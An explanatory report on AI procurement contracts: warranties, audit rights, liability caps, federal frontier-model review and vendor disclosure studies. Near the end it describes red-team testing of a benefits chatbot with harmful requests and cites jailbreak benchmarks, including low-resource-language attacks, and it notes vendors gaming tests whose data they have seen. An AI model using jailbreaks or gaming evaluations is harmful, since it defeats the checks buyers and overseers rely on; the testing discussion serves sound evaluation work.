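# Contract clauses for AI safety review, and penalties for misleading safety claims

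## What a purchase contract can ask of an AI provider

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence buy it from another company, as software or as access to an online service. As well as setting the terms of delivery and payment, the contract can require the seller to provide evidence about safety, such as the results of certain tests, a log of past failures, or a chance for an outside expert to try the system before anyone relies on it. Several bodies now publish model clauses for this purpose. *Contract clauses*, a guide from the Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, lists sets from the European Union, the Australian government and the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments.

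The provider is the company that sells the AI system or a service built on one. Often a separate developer trained the underlying model, and that developer may never deal with the buyer. A safety claim is any statement the provider makes about the system's risks, safeguards, test results or safety practices. Buyers have few ways to check these claims.

### Why the buyer knows less

The provider has seen the system fail during development and knows which problems it fixed and which remained in the product, while the buyer has seen a demonstration and some sales documents. This knowledge gap is wide in government. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) attribute it to corporate secrecy, scarce technical staff, the buyer's absence from the design work and the complexity of the systems. They cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman, who analysed open records requests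 to 42 US agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic facts about their own AI systems, such as what training data the developers had used.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk, competitive pressure and doubt about how readers will interpret an answer discourage AI providers from disclosing information, and that providers gain little from giving detailed answers. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early warning systems that vendors control, notes that vendors invoke trade secret protection for their algorithms and training data, while purchasers often lack the capacity to evaluate a system or to negotiate with a large technology firm.

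Even a well-funded buyer can have too few people who understand the evidence an AI provider supplies. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed five agencies. Officials at all five said that limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers made it hard to buy AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, staff on a project to speed up benefits decisions struggled to write criteria for choosing among the bidders. GAO looked closely at only 13 purchases and does not generalise from them, but these are large federal departments, and a county office will rarely be better staffed.

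A buyer can refuse to pay for an AI system unless it sees the test results, which gives the provider a financial reason to share them. The buyer does not need a statute to demand them. Once the provider agrees in the contract, it owes the buyer that evidence just as it owes the software. However, a provider with many other customers can refuse and lose only one sale.

In a hypothetical purchase, a U.S. state agency that pays out food and housing aid wants a benefits assistant, a chat system that answers applicants' questions and drafts eligibility notes for caseworkers. It will pay $2 million a year to an integrator, a firm that assembles products from other companies' parts. The language model comes from a separate developer, with which the agency has no contract. The agency cannot see how the integrator tests the product, and the integrator cannot see how the developer trained the model.

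### The basic terms

Suppose the integrator's bid states that the assistant never gives an eligibility answer when an applicant's file is incomplete. In a brochure, that is only a safety claim. If the agency writes it into the contract as a warranty, the integrator is promising that it is true, and the agency has a remedy if it is false. Depending on the wording, the remedy may be a repair, a refund, damages or the right to end the contract. The agency ordinarily has to show only that the assistant answered when a file was incomplete, not that the integrator lied or was careless.

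An attestation is a signed statement by the provider that it meets some requirement, for instance that it tests every new release for wrong eligibility answers. An outside party may not have checked it. Its value to the agency depends largely on its place in the contract. If the contract makes the attestation one of the provider's warranties, a false one is a breach. If the attestation is only in the bid file, and the signed contract has a clause making it the entire agreement, the agency may find the attestation hard to rely on.

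To find out whether either kind of statement is true, the agency needs to investigate for itself or send a reviewer, meaning a person or body that tests or audits on its behalf. An access right lets the reviewer test the system, for example by asking the assistant a thousand questions from invented applicants and counting the wrong answers. An audit right gives the reviewer access to the provider's records, processes, premises and staff. The reviewer can then read the integrator's complaint log and ask an engineer why nobody acted on an error that a caseworker reported in March. An agency with only one of these rights will have trouble proving many of the claims it might want to bring, because tests show how the system behaves now, while records show what the provider knew and when.

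A buyer can lose such rights when contract documents conflict. A modern software contract combines the buyer's terms, the provider's bid, an order form, the provider's standard terms on a web page, and perhaps the model developer's usage policy. If the buyer's terms permit outside testing but the provider's standard terms prohibit automated probing, the order of precedence determines whether testing is allowed. This is the rule for which document governs when two of them conflict. The problem is most acute for ready-made products, where negotiation starts from the provider's own licence. The Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers of such products to compare the standard licence with their requirements and identify the gaps. Buyers of customised systems can write their requirements into the contract.

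A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. If the cap in the example equals one year's fees, the agency can recover at most $2 million, even if it spends $5 million reopening cases that the assistant got wrong. A low cap therefore greatly reduces the financial value of a strong warranty. If the agency asks for a higher cap, the provider will charge for the extra risk or walk away. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or cause it to fail, and that even the most stringent contract is no failsafe.

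Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. A mother whom the assistant wrongly steers away from applying for food aid may have rights under public law, but she ordinarily cannot sue on the warranty, because the integrator made its promise to the agency. A contract can give outsiders rights of their own as named beneficiaries, though providers have good reason to resist that. The same rule normally keeps the agency from enforcing the integrator's contract with the model developer. The usual workaround is a flowdown clause, which requires the integrator to include the agency's terms in that contract. Even then, it is normally up to the integrator to enforce those terms, and it may not want to quarrel with its most important supplier. The agency can also choose to ignore a breach, which can be tempting if caseworkers depend on the assistant every day.

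### From the call for bids to exit

Each of these terms applies at a particular stage of a purchase. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives a useful guide to the sequence in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum that tells federal agencies how to buy AI. It covers contracts from calls for bids issued since the end of September 2025, but not national security systems or common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor. It does not bind states, so the agency in the example can only borrow from it.

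**Call for bids.** Before an agency invites bids, OMB wants a team from across the agency, with people who know law, privacy, security and data as well as purchasing, to list the likely risks. The team also makes a first judgement on whether the use is "high-impact", OMB's label for AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, including their access to critical government services. The benefits assistant could well qualify if caseworkers rely on its notes. When practicable, a federal agency must disclose a high-impact use in the call for bids, and it must tell bidders what documentation they will have to provide. The agency should also set its conditions of sale in the call. It can require test results and a signed attestation with each bid, and reject a bidder that supplies neither. Its bargaining position is strongest at this stage, because several firms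 want the contract and none has it yet.

*Fairness Theatre* describes how AI features can enter public bodies without a review, through low-cost purchases, subscriptions and philanthropic donations.

Before awarding a contract, a federal agency must test the proposed systems as far as practicable. The signed contract then fixes the warranties, the access and audit rights, the order of precedence and the liability cap. If the agency forgot something, it will have to buy it later or do without. GAO found that officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get a tool for planning against natural disasters because they could not meet their deadlines through a new one. This limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. On another of the agency's projects, which assesses damage from geospatial data,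 officials could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners because they had not obtained the necessary data rights at the award.

**Acceptance** is the buyer's agreement that the delivered system matches the contract. The price is normally due at that point, and afterwards the buyer usually has to prove any defect it alleges. Before accepting the assistant, the state agency would be wise to run it on closed cases whose correct outcome it already knows. OMB requires federal agencies to choose their own test data for independent evaluations and says the vendor should not have access to it. A provider that has studied the test data can tune the system to pass.

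**Use.** This stage takes up most of a contract's life, and most of the trouble arises here because the system keeps changing. If the model developer replaces its model in the ninth month and the integrator passes the new version on, the acceptance test no longer applies to the product in use. Access rights, audit rights and duties to notify the buyer all apply at this stage. OMB requires terms that let a federal agency evaluate the system regularly, and suggests doing so quarterly or twice a year. Vendors must allow the access and time for these evaluations. The agency may let the vendor run the tests, but must then monitor them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, where practicable. The contract also may not stop the agency from sharing the results internally.

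OMB is less strict about changes to the product. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. It asks them only to consider requiring notice of new AI features. GAO found a federal purchase of maintenance-tracking software that included a chatbot nobody had requested, which the vendor had offered as an extra.

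**Renewal or exit.** OMB's rules apply when an agency extends an older contract, so a federal buyer can use the extension to add testing rights that the original lacked. OMB also recommends deciding in advance what would make the agency stop using a system, such as a rise in cost or a decline in performance. The threat to leave gives the agency bargaining power only if leaving is practical. The benefits agency would need its conversation records and caseworkers' corrections back in a usable form, with enough time to move them, since applicants may still be appealing decisions that relied on them. It would also need a way to keep paying benefits after the contract ends, or its right to terminate for a false safety claim would be weak.

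### What the law already requires

As of December 2026 no statute would give the agency most of this. The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on those models, which helps an integrator more than its customer. The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists access to essential services among those fields. For AI inside products covered by other EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless their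 design changes significantly before then. A European agency that put a benefits assistant into service today could complete a three-year contract before those duties applied.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The law also forbids certain false statements about catastrophic risk. It limits that term to the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or escape from its developer's control. An assistant that wrongly told 3,000 families they did not qualify for food aid would fall far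 short of this definition. The law also ordinarily does not cover an integrator that only builds on someone else's model.

SB 53 also wouldn't give the agency much information about the model it depends on. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the law exempts those reports from public records requests. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. A buyer that wants to be notified of failures in the underlying model has to require it in its own contract.

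Other states are adding requirements, but unevenly. New York's RAISE Act, which Davis Polk (2026) summarises, will require disclosures, risk documents and incident reports from frontier developers from 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets deadlines during 2027 for carrying out two new laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors. In November, Random Lengths News reported, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for mandatory independent testing, which are still only proposals. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law built around notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said the change removed many safety and testing requirements. An agency that had written those requirements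 into a signed contract would have kept them.

Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and the head of the privacy group both doubted that a comprehensive law would come within a year. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models above the same 10^26 threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, though one of its sponsors is rewriting that clause to preserve stronger state laws. The bill exempts state procurement, so the agency could keep asking for tests and audits in its contracts even if the original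 version passed.

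## Safety review as a condition of sale

The benefits agency can make a safety review a condition of sale in its call for bids. It can use the review to decide who may compete or how to rank the bidders. Every provider tests something, so requiring only evidence of "safety testing" would exclude almost nobody. A usable condition specifies the kind of review, who may carry it out, which version of the system it must cover, how old it may be, and what proof the bidder must attach.

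### A minimum or a scoring advantage

In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, describes two ways to use a safety review when choosing a supplier. A review can be a "floor", a pass/fail minimum that a bidder must meet to be eligible. It can also be a "discriminator", a scoring advantage that improves a bidder's technical rating or makes its bid look less risky, though a bidder without a review may still win.

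Suppose the benefits agency scores bids out of 100 and reserves 15 points for a completed outside review. One integrator has no review and earns 78 points on everything else. A rival earns only 70 on everything else but has a review, so it wins with 85. The loser has a reason to get a review before the next call for bids, and so does every other firm that follows the result. After a few rounds, most serious bidders will have one, and the 15 points will no longer separate them. The agency can then require a review and lose few bidders. Tillipman argues that a scoring advantage is often the more powerful tool at first, since it changes what firms do before anyone announces a mandate.

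If the review had been worth 5 points instead of 15, the integrator without one would have won by 78 to 75. A minimum requirement avoids this problem, but an agency that imposes one too early may have a single eligible bidder, or none.

### From voluntary review to purchasing rule

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Tillipman argues that US federal purchasing can make this review compulsory in practice, though no law requires it. Congress could do this by statute, the executive branch through its own rules, and individual agencies through their solicitations (calls for bids).

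Her model for a statute is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products conformed, and other public bodies and companies began to ask for the same documents. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into a product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, so a rule about government purchases also changed the commercial market. No such statute supports the frontier review, and there may never be one.

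Executive rules need no vote in Congress. The president signs an order, OMB turns it into a memorandum, and agencies put the memorandum's requirements into their contracts, sometimes through interim guidance that takes effect before the formal regulations change. This has already happened with an order against "woke AI". After OMB issued its memorandum on unbiased AI, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers to insert a matching clause, which also binds subcontractors at every tier. The department treats compliance as "material" to eligibility for award and payment, and warns that it may terminate a firm's contract for noncompliance. The order concerns political neutrality rather than safety, but agencies could use the same process to require a safety review.

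Tillipman's two closest precedents also began as executive policy. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, started as OMB guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services. It quickly became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, is a Pentagon scheme for defence contractors that grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information. A standard defence clause now enforces it wherever a contract specifies a CMMC level. Industry pushback narrowed CMMC and slowed its rollout for years, which is a reason not to expect quick results.

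The least visible way to make safety review a condition of sale is through individual solicitations. A contracting officer can add participation in the frontier review to the scoring criteria. If participation bears on matters such as security, the officer may also consider it when deciding whether a firm is "responsible", meaning fit to perform the contract. A main contractor can require its suppliers to participate too, and it has a strong motive to do so, because a failure further up the supply chain could make one of its certifications to the government false. It may then face a claim under the False Claims Act, the US law that makes those who knowingly submit false claims for federal money pay three times the damages plus penalties. A model developer with no government contract can therefore become subject to government terms through its customers.

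Tillipman expects agencies to welcome a central review because few of them can themselves judge a frontier model's hacking abilities, and no agency wants to be the one that chose the model behind a major cyber incident. But her forecast is based on neighbouring fields, and the frontier review, unlike FedRAMP, gives vendors no public baseline to work towards.

### The federal review a solicitation could cite

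The government's civilian testing programme began before the June order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its predecessor have had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's statement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In March CAISI had also agreed to support evaluations for a General Services Administration platform on which federal agencies try out AI tools. The General Services Administration has also written its own contract clause for language models.

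Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can test the models' underlying capabilities. That suits a national security test, but a buyer receives the model with its safeguards on, usually inside someone else's product. A CAISI evaluation of the language model would give the benefits agency very little information about whether the assistant invents eligibility rules.

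All of this testing depends on developers' consent. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in May that the president probably could not force developers to submit models for vetting. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards defence needs. It lets the government gather information from companies, but Ball and Frazier did not think that power covers forcing a company to disclose a model. They thought developers would agree to a short testing window anyway, to avoid blame if a model they had withheld from testing later caused a wave of cyberattacks.

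Tillipman adds a commercial reason, that the big developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more. They had also watched a contract dispute between Anthropic and the government lead to a supply-chain risk designation and a government-wide order to stop using the company's technology. Courts have since issued conflicting rulings.

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process measures the cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask for that decision and give the government access to a covered model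 for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

As Tillipman points out, a covered designation is closer to a risk label than a seal of approval. It means a model is good enough at hacking to need special handling. A solicitation that gave points for the designation would reward dangerous capability, so a careful agency would give them for taking part in the review instead. Those points would still cover only cyber risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, noted that other gaps could arise if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

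Officials completed the framework roughly on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether a company took part. OpenAI did disclose that it took part, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of its Astra model "productive". In early November the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses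 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The civilian office has become a weaker source of evidence for buyers. It stopped publishing its assessments after the June order. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

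If a federal agency wrote "has completed the frontier review" into a solicitation today, it would be asking for a credential that has no public definition. A developer could state that it took part in the review, but an integrator bidding with that developer's model might have no way to check.

Another voluntary arrangement may produce an auditor's report, which would be easier to attach to a bid. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord, signed by six companies on 29 September, that promises internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A buyer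 could ask for the auditor's report, though the developer will have chosen the auditor.

### A standard that bidders cannot see

Tillipman objects mainly to the secrecy of the standard. Suppose a federal solicitation gives 15 points for the frontier review, and an integrator loses by 10 points because its model's developer never went through the review. The integrator can challenge the solicitation's terms or argue that the agency scored its bid wrongly, but it probably cannot obtain the benchmark, because the threshold is classified. Under the order, officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The NSA director could also designate a model whose developer never asked for a decision.

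Keeping the review framework secret favours the companies that have already seen it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. The large firms had read it, while the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. If agencies begin to reward participation in the review, a small developer will have to prepare for a process whose terms its larger competitors already know.

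Tillipman accepts that some secrecy is necessary. Developers would quickly game a test if its prompts, attack methods and scoring rubrics were public, just as vendors could if they had the test data that OMB tells agencies to withhold. She wants the government to publish its method and explain what a designation means, but keep the threat details in a classified annex. She would make CAISI responsible for the public standards and let the NSA contribute what it knows about threats.

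A central tester with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies and industry influence. She proposes splitting the work among accredited outside assessors, who would run the tests under common rules. The design is sound, but CAISI already lacked the resources and legal basis for it in June, as she acknowledged, and its position has worsened since.

### California's provider attestations

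California is developing a condition that relies on vendors' own statements. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, signed on 30 March 2026, gave the state's Department of General Services and Department of Technology 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Vendors would have to attest to their policies and explain them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the order put no immediate duties on companies. Duties would begin only when the state builds the recommendations into its contracting.

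The deadline fell on 28 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California issued order on artificial intelligence procurement standards*. The recommendations do not appear to be public as of early December, and it is unclear whether the two departments delivered them. California's September order on AI auditors, issued seven weeks after the deadline, includes a passage on N-5-26 that describes its aims of protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy but mentions no certifications. The recommendations that Newsom released in November are a separate set. A panel of four experts drew them up as a blueprint for legislation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies bidding for Californian contracts cannot yet know what certifications they will have to sign.

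The value of the attestations will depend on what the departments require in them. If a vendor only has to state that it has a policy on, say, biased outputs, any vendor can pass by writing one. Requiring vendors to explain the policy is more useful, because the agency can compare the explanation with rival bids and copy it into the contract as a warranty. Either way, the state would be relying on the provider's account of itself. California's two new laws on verifiers and auditors let the state certify verifiers but do not require any company to get an audit as a condition of doing business there, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. State buyers could create some demand for audits by giving bids extra points for a certified verifier's report.

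N-5-26 also asks for changes to the state's rules on suspending contractors, so that California could bar vendors that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The state's chief information security officer must also review federal supply-chain risk designations independently and bypass any that seem improper, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. Without this review, a federal dispute with one developer could reduce the number of bidders for California's contracts. The federal government may object to parts of the programme, and Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) warns that opponents may challenge the requirements as "onerous" under a federal order, though they do not directly contradict federal guidance.

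### Proposals to require review of federal suppliers

Two proposals would make federal review a minimum requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to President Trump on 11 May asking for federal contracts to depend on a completed pre-deployment evaluation and "a greenlight for release". The evaluation would follow methods that CAISI and its parent institute develop. The group did not say which office would give the greenlight. It suggested covering developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Affiliated companies would count together, so that a developer could not avoid review by splitting itself up. Reviewers would look at cyber risk and at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

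The letter also addresses a conflict of interest that purchasing creates, since the government would be judging models made by companies it bargains with and sometimes litigates against. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked that reviewers step aside while their agency is in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action involving the developer. It wanted Congress to write the arrangement into law because a later president could cancel an order. In August, the group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) went further, proposing a federal regulator with binding safety standards that could never fall below a level already set.

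OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the June order, proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems on government devices unless the systems have undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". In sensitive settings, agencies also could not buy products that rely on unevaluated frontier models, so the rule would affect integrators as well as developers. The evaluation would examine the system as deployed, with its safeguards, which is much closer to what a buyer needs than a test of the model alone.

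However, OpenAI's condition requires an evaluation but not a good result. The same blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI does not explain whether agencies could then buy that model. Read strictly, the condition would keep the model out of government until CAISI finished its evaluation, but read loosely, it would become a formality whenever CAISI was short of staff.

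In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) considers the purchasing condition one of the blueprint's more enforceable parts, because the government controls its own buying and needs no new authority. But Khan cautions that no recognised evaluation exists yet, and that if only a few companies can get one, the rule could in effect restrict the government to a short list of incumbents. OpenAI already has a testing agreement with CAISI, so it would start on that list.

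## Writing a safety claim so that it can be tested

A safety review can help a buyer choose between bidders, but it does not oblige the winner to keep the system as safe as the reviewers found it. The buyer needs a warranty for that, and most of what providers publish about safety is not a warranty. Their claims appear in product pages, blog posts and system cards (developers' reports on a new model's tests and risks), all of which standard contracts usually exclude.

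### Why most safety claims bind nobody

Under an "entire agreement" clause, the agreement consists only of the contract documents, so it excludes anything the provider wrote in a brochure or promised in a sales meeting. Under an "as is" clause, the customer accepts the product with its faults, and the provider promises nothing about quality beyond what the contract states.

In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late November 2026, the company warrants only that it has authority to sign and that signing breaks none of its corporate rules. It provides its services and their outputs "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate or complete. The agreement consists of the terms and a set of listed documents, including the usage policy and the price page. System cards are not listed, though a term elsewhere could incorporate one by reference.

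Google Cloud warrants its authority to sign and its compliance with the law, and disclaims other warranties. Under its terms as of April 2026, the customer also has no remedy for statements outside the agreement, even negligent ones, though Google does not exclude liability for fraud. A buyer misled by a blog post would therefore have to show something close to a lie, which is much harder than showing that the post was wrong.

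OpenAI has offered slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement*, it warranted that its services would conform "in all material respects" with its documentation, defined as whatever documentation it gives the customer or makes public. A buyer could argue that this covers a system card. OpenAI could reply that "documentation" means technical guides, and that a card reporting a 99% refusal rate describes one past test and does not guarantee later performance. The definition is loose enough that either side might win. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records a revised agreement in force since January 2026. According to its *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026), the terms in July still disclaimed any guarantee that the services would meet the customer's requirements. ConductAtlas found similar clauses on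 292 of the 352 platforms it follows.

These terms also affect the benefits agency, even though it buys from an integrator. If the integrator gets its model "as is" but promises the agency that the assistant will refuse harmful requests, the integrator alone carries the risk of the model's failures, so it may try to pass the same disclaimers on to the agency.

A buyer that deals directly with a developer has to put its warranty in a document that can override the developer's standard terms. OpenAI's 2025 terms void any conditions that a customer adds in its own purchase order, but they rank the order form above the general agreement. Google ranks the order form above everything except its data processing addendum. Changing Anthropic's terms requires an amendment signed by both sides.

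### What providers disclose when buyers ask

Buyers can also ask each bidder for specific facts before signing. The best evidence on the answers they get comes from Kuehnert and colleagues' study of the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors use the form. Its first questions cover the system's purpose, intended domain and training data. Sacramento County's local copy, the *AI FactSheet*, includes questions about which metrics the vendor uses and how well the system currently performs on them.

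The researchers analysed 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in all. Two researchers separately scored the sheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), then resolved their disagreements. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit.

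Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score. One vendor wrote that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten sheets did somewhat better by naming the type of data, such as old project files from city permit offices, but vendors rarely said which cities the files came from.

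The answers on performance matter most for a warranty, and 21 sheets gave no results. In 18 of those, the vendor named a metric but gave no number. Other vendors gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Some vendors listed business benefits instead, and one claimed a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time. Many left the field for responsible AI policies blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

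The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors assumed that anything they wrote to a public agency could reach a competitor through a records request. Vendors building on another company's model often did not know how the developer had trained it. The coalition posts completed sheets in a searchable public registry, so vendors treated the form partly as an advertisement. The coalition's reviewers check mainly that a sheet is complete. Some buyers did not want technical detail. A city finance specialist told the researchers that what mattered was how the product solved the problem.

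Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheets work poorly as assessments but well for starting conversations. One vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process". This answer is not evidence that the system is fair, but it lets the agency ask who does the reviewing and what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the system. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave honest but imperfect answers because it trusted that the form was not a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on the sheets alone, and local governments to add independent audits, pilots or tests of the system.

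The sample is small, and its vendors had already joined a disclosure effort, so vendors outside the coalition may well disclose less. The researchers also had to adapt a rubric that was not designed for this form, and they did not check whether the answers were true. Still, finding the missing numbers took only simple counting. Attaching a completed sheet to the contract unchanged would not help the agency much. TechBetter's *New research*, a summary of the study, quotes a chatbot vendor that claimed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests", which no test result could contradict.

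### Turning a claim into a warranty

Buyers' guides agree that a contract needs measurable standards, but wording them is difficult. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a procurement guide for justice agencies, tells buyers to have vendors propose metrics and then to specify the accuracy, reliability and consistency they require. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026) lists the absence of performance benchmarks as a red flag.

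Suppose the integrator's FactSheet states that the benefits assistant "reliably refuses harmful requests". After some follow-up questions, the agency could turn that into this warranty:

> The provider warrants that the assistant, in the release and configuration listed in Schedule A, gives a harmful answer to at most 1% of requests from the test pool. The reviewer will test the assistant before acceptance, every three months after that, and within 14 days of any change to Schedule A. For each test, the reviewer will draw 3,000 requests at random from the pool, send each one once in a new conversation, and score the answers under Schedule B. If 40 or more answers are harmful, the provider will correct the fault within 30 days and pay for a new test.

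Schedule A must list the model version, the integrator's standing instructions to the model, its content filters and the files the assistant can open, because all of these affect the assistant's answers. If the schedule lists only the model version, the integrator could loosen a filter the day after the test and still match the schedule.

The test pool defines what "harmful" means in this purchase. It might include requests to reveal another family's file, to forge a payslip, or to help someone collect a dead relative's benefits. The parties should agree on the categories and each category's share of the pool. The reviewer should then write the requests and keep them secret from the integrator. The integrator also needs the model developer's permission for the test, because a reviewer who sends harmful requests is trying to bypass the model's safety measures, which OpenAI's 2025 terms, for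 example, forbid customers to do.

Schedule B, the scoring rule, can matter more than anything else in the clause. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, on three open-weight models. Attacks written in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when the researchers scored the answers by keyword matching, but 2.7% of the time when another language model judged them under stricter instructions. Keyword matching typically counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so even a useless answer can count as harmful. If the contract does not fix the rule, the agency and the integrator could run the same test in good faith and get results that differ by a factor of 35.

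A stricter automatic scorer also makes mistakes. *JailMeter* (2026) presents one that counts an attack as successful only if the answer fully delivers what the malicious question asked for. It agreed with human labels on all but about nine of 330 difficult cases (97.27%). A scorer that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers would report about 60 failures in 3,000 for an assistant that never failed, which is twice the 1% threshold. Ordinary refusals are easier to score than JailMeter's test cases, so the real error rate would probably be lower. Even so, Schedule B should have a person check every answer the scorer flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

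### How many trials a 1% claim needs

Each request the reviewer sends is a trial, and a harmful answer is a failure. If the assistant's true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 trials. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. So if the reviewer sends 299 requests and sees no failures, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support a claim, at the same confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. A promise of 0.1% would need 2,995 such trials.

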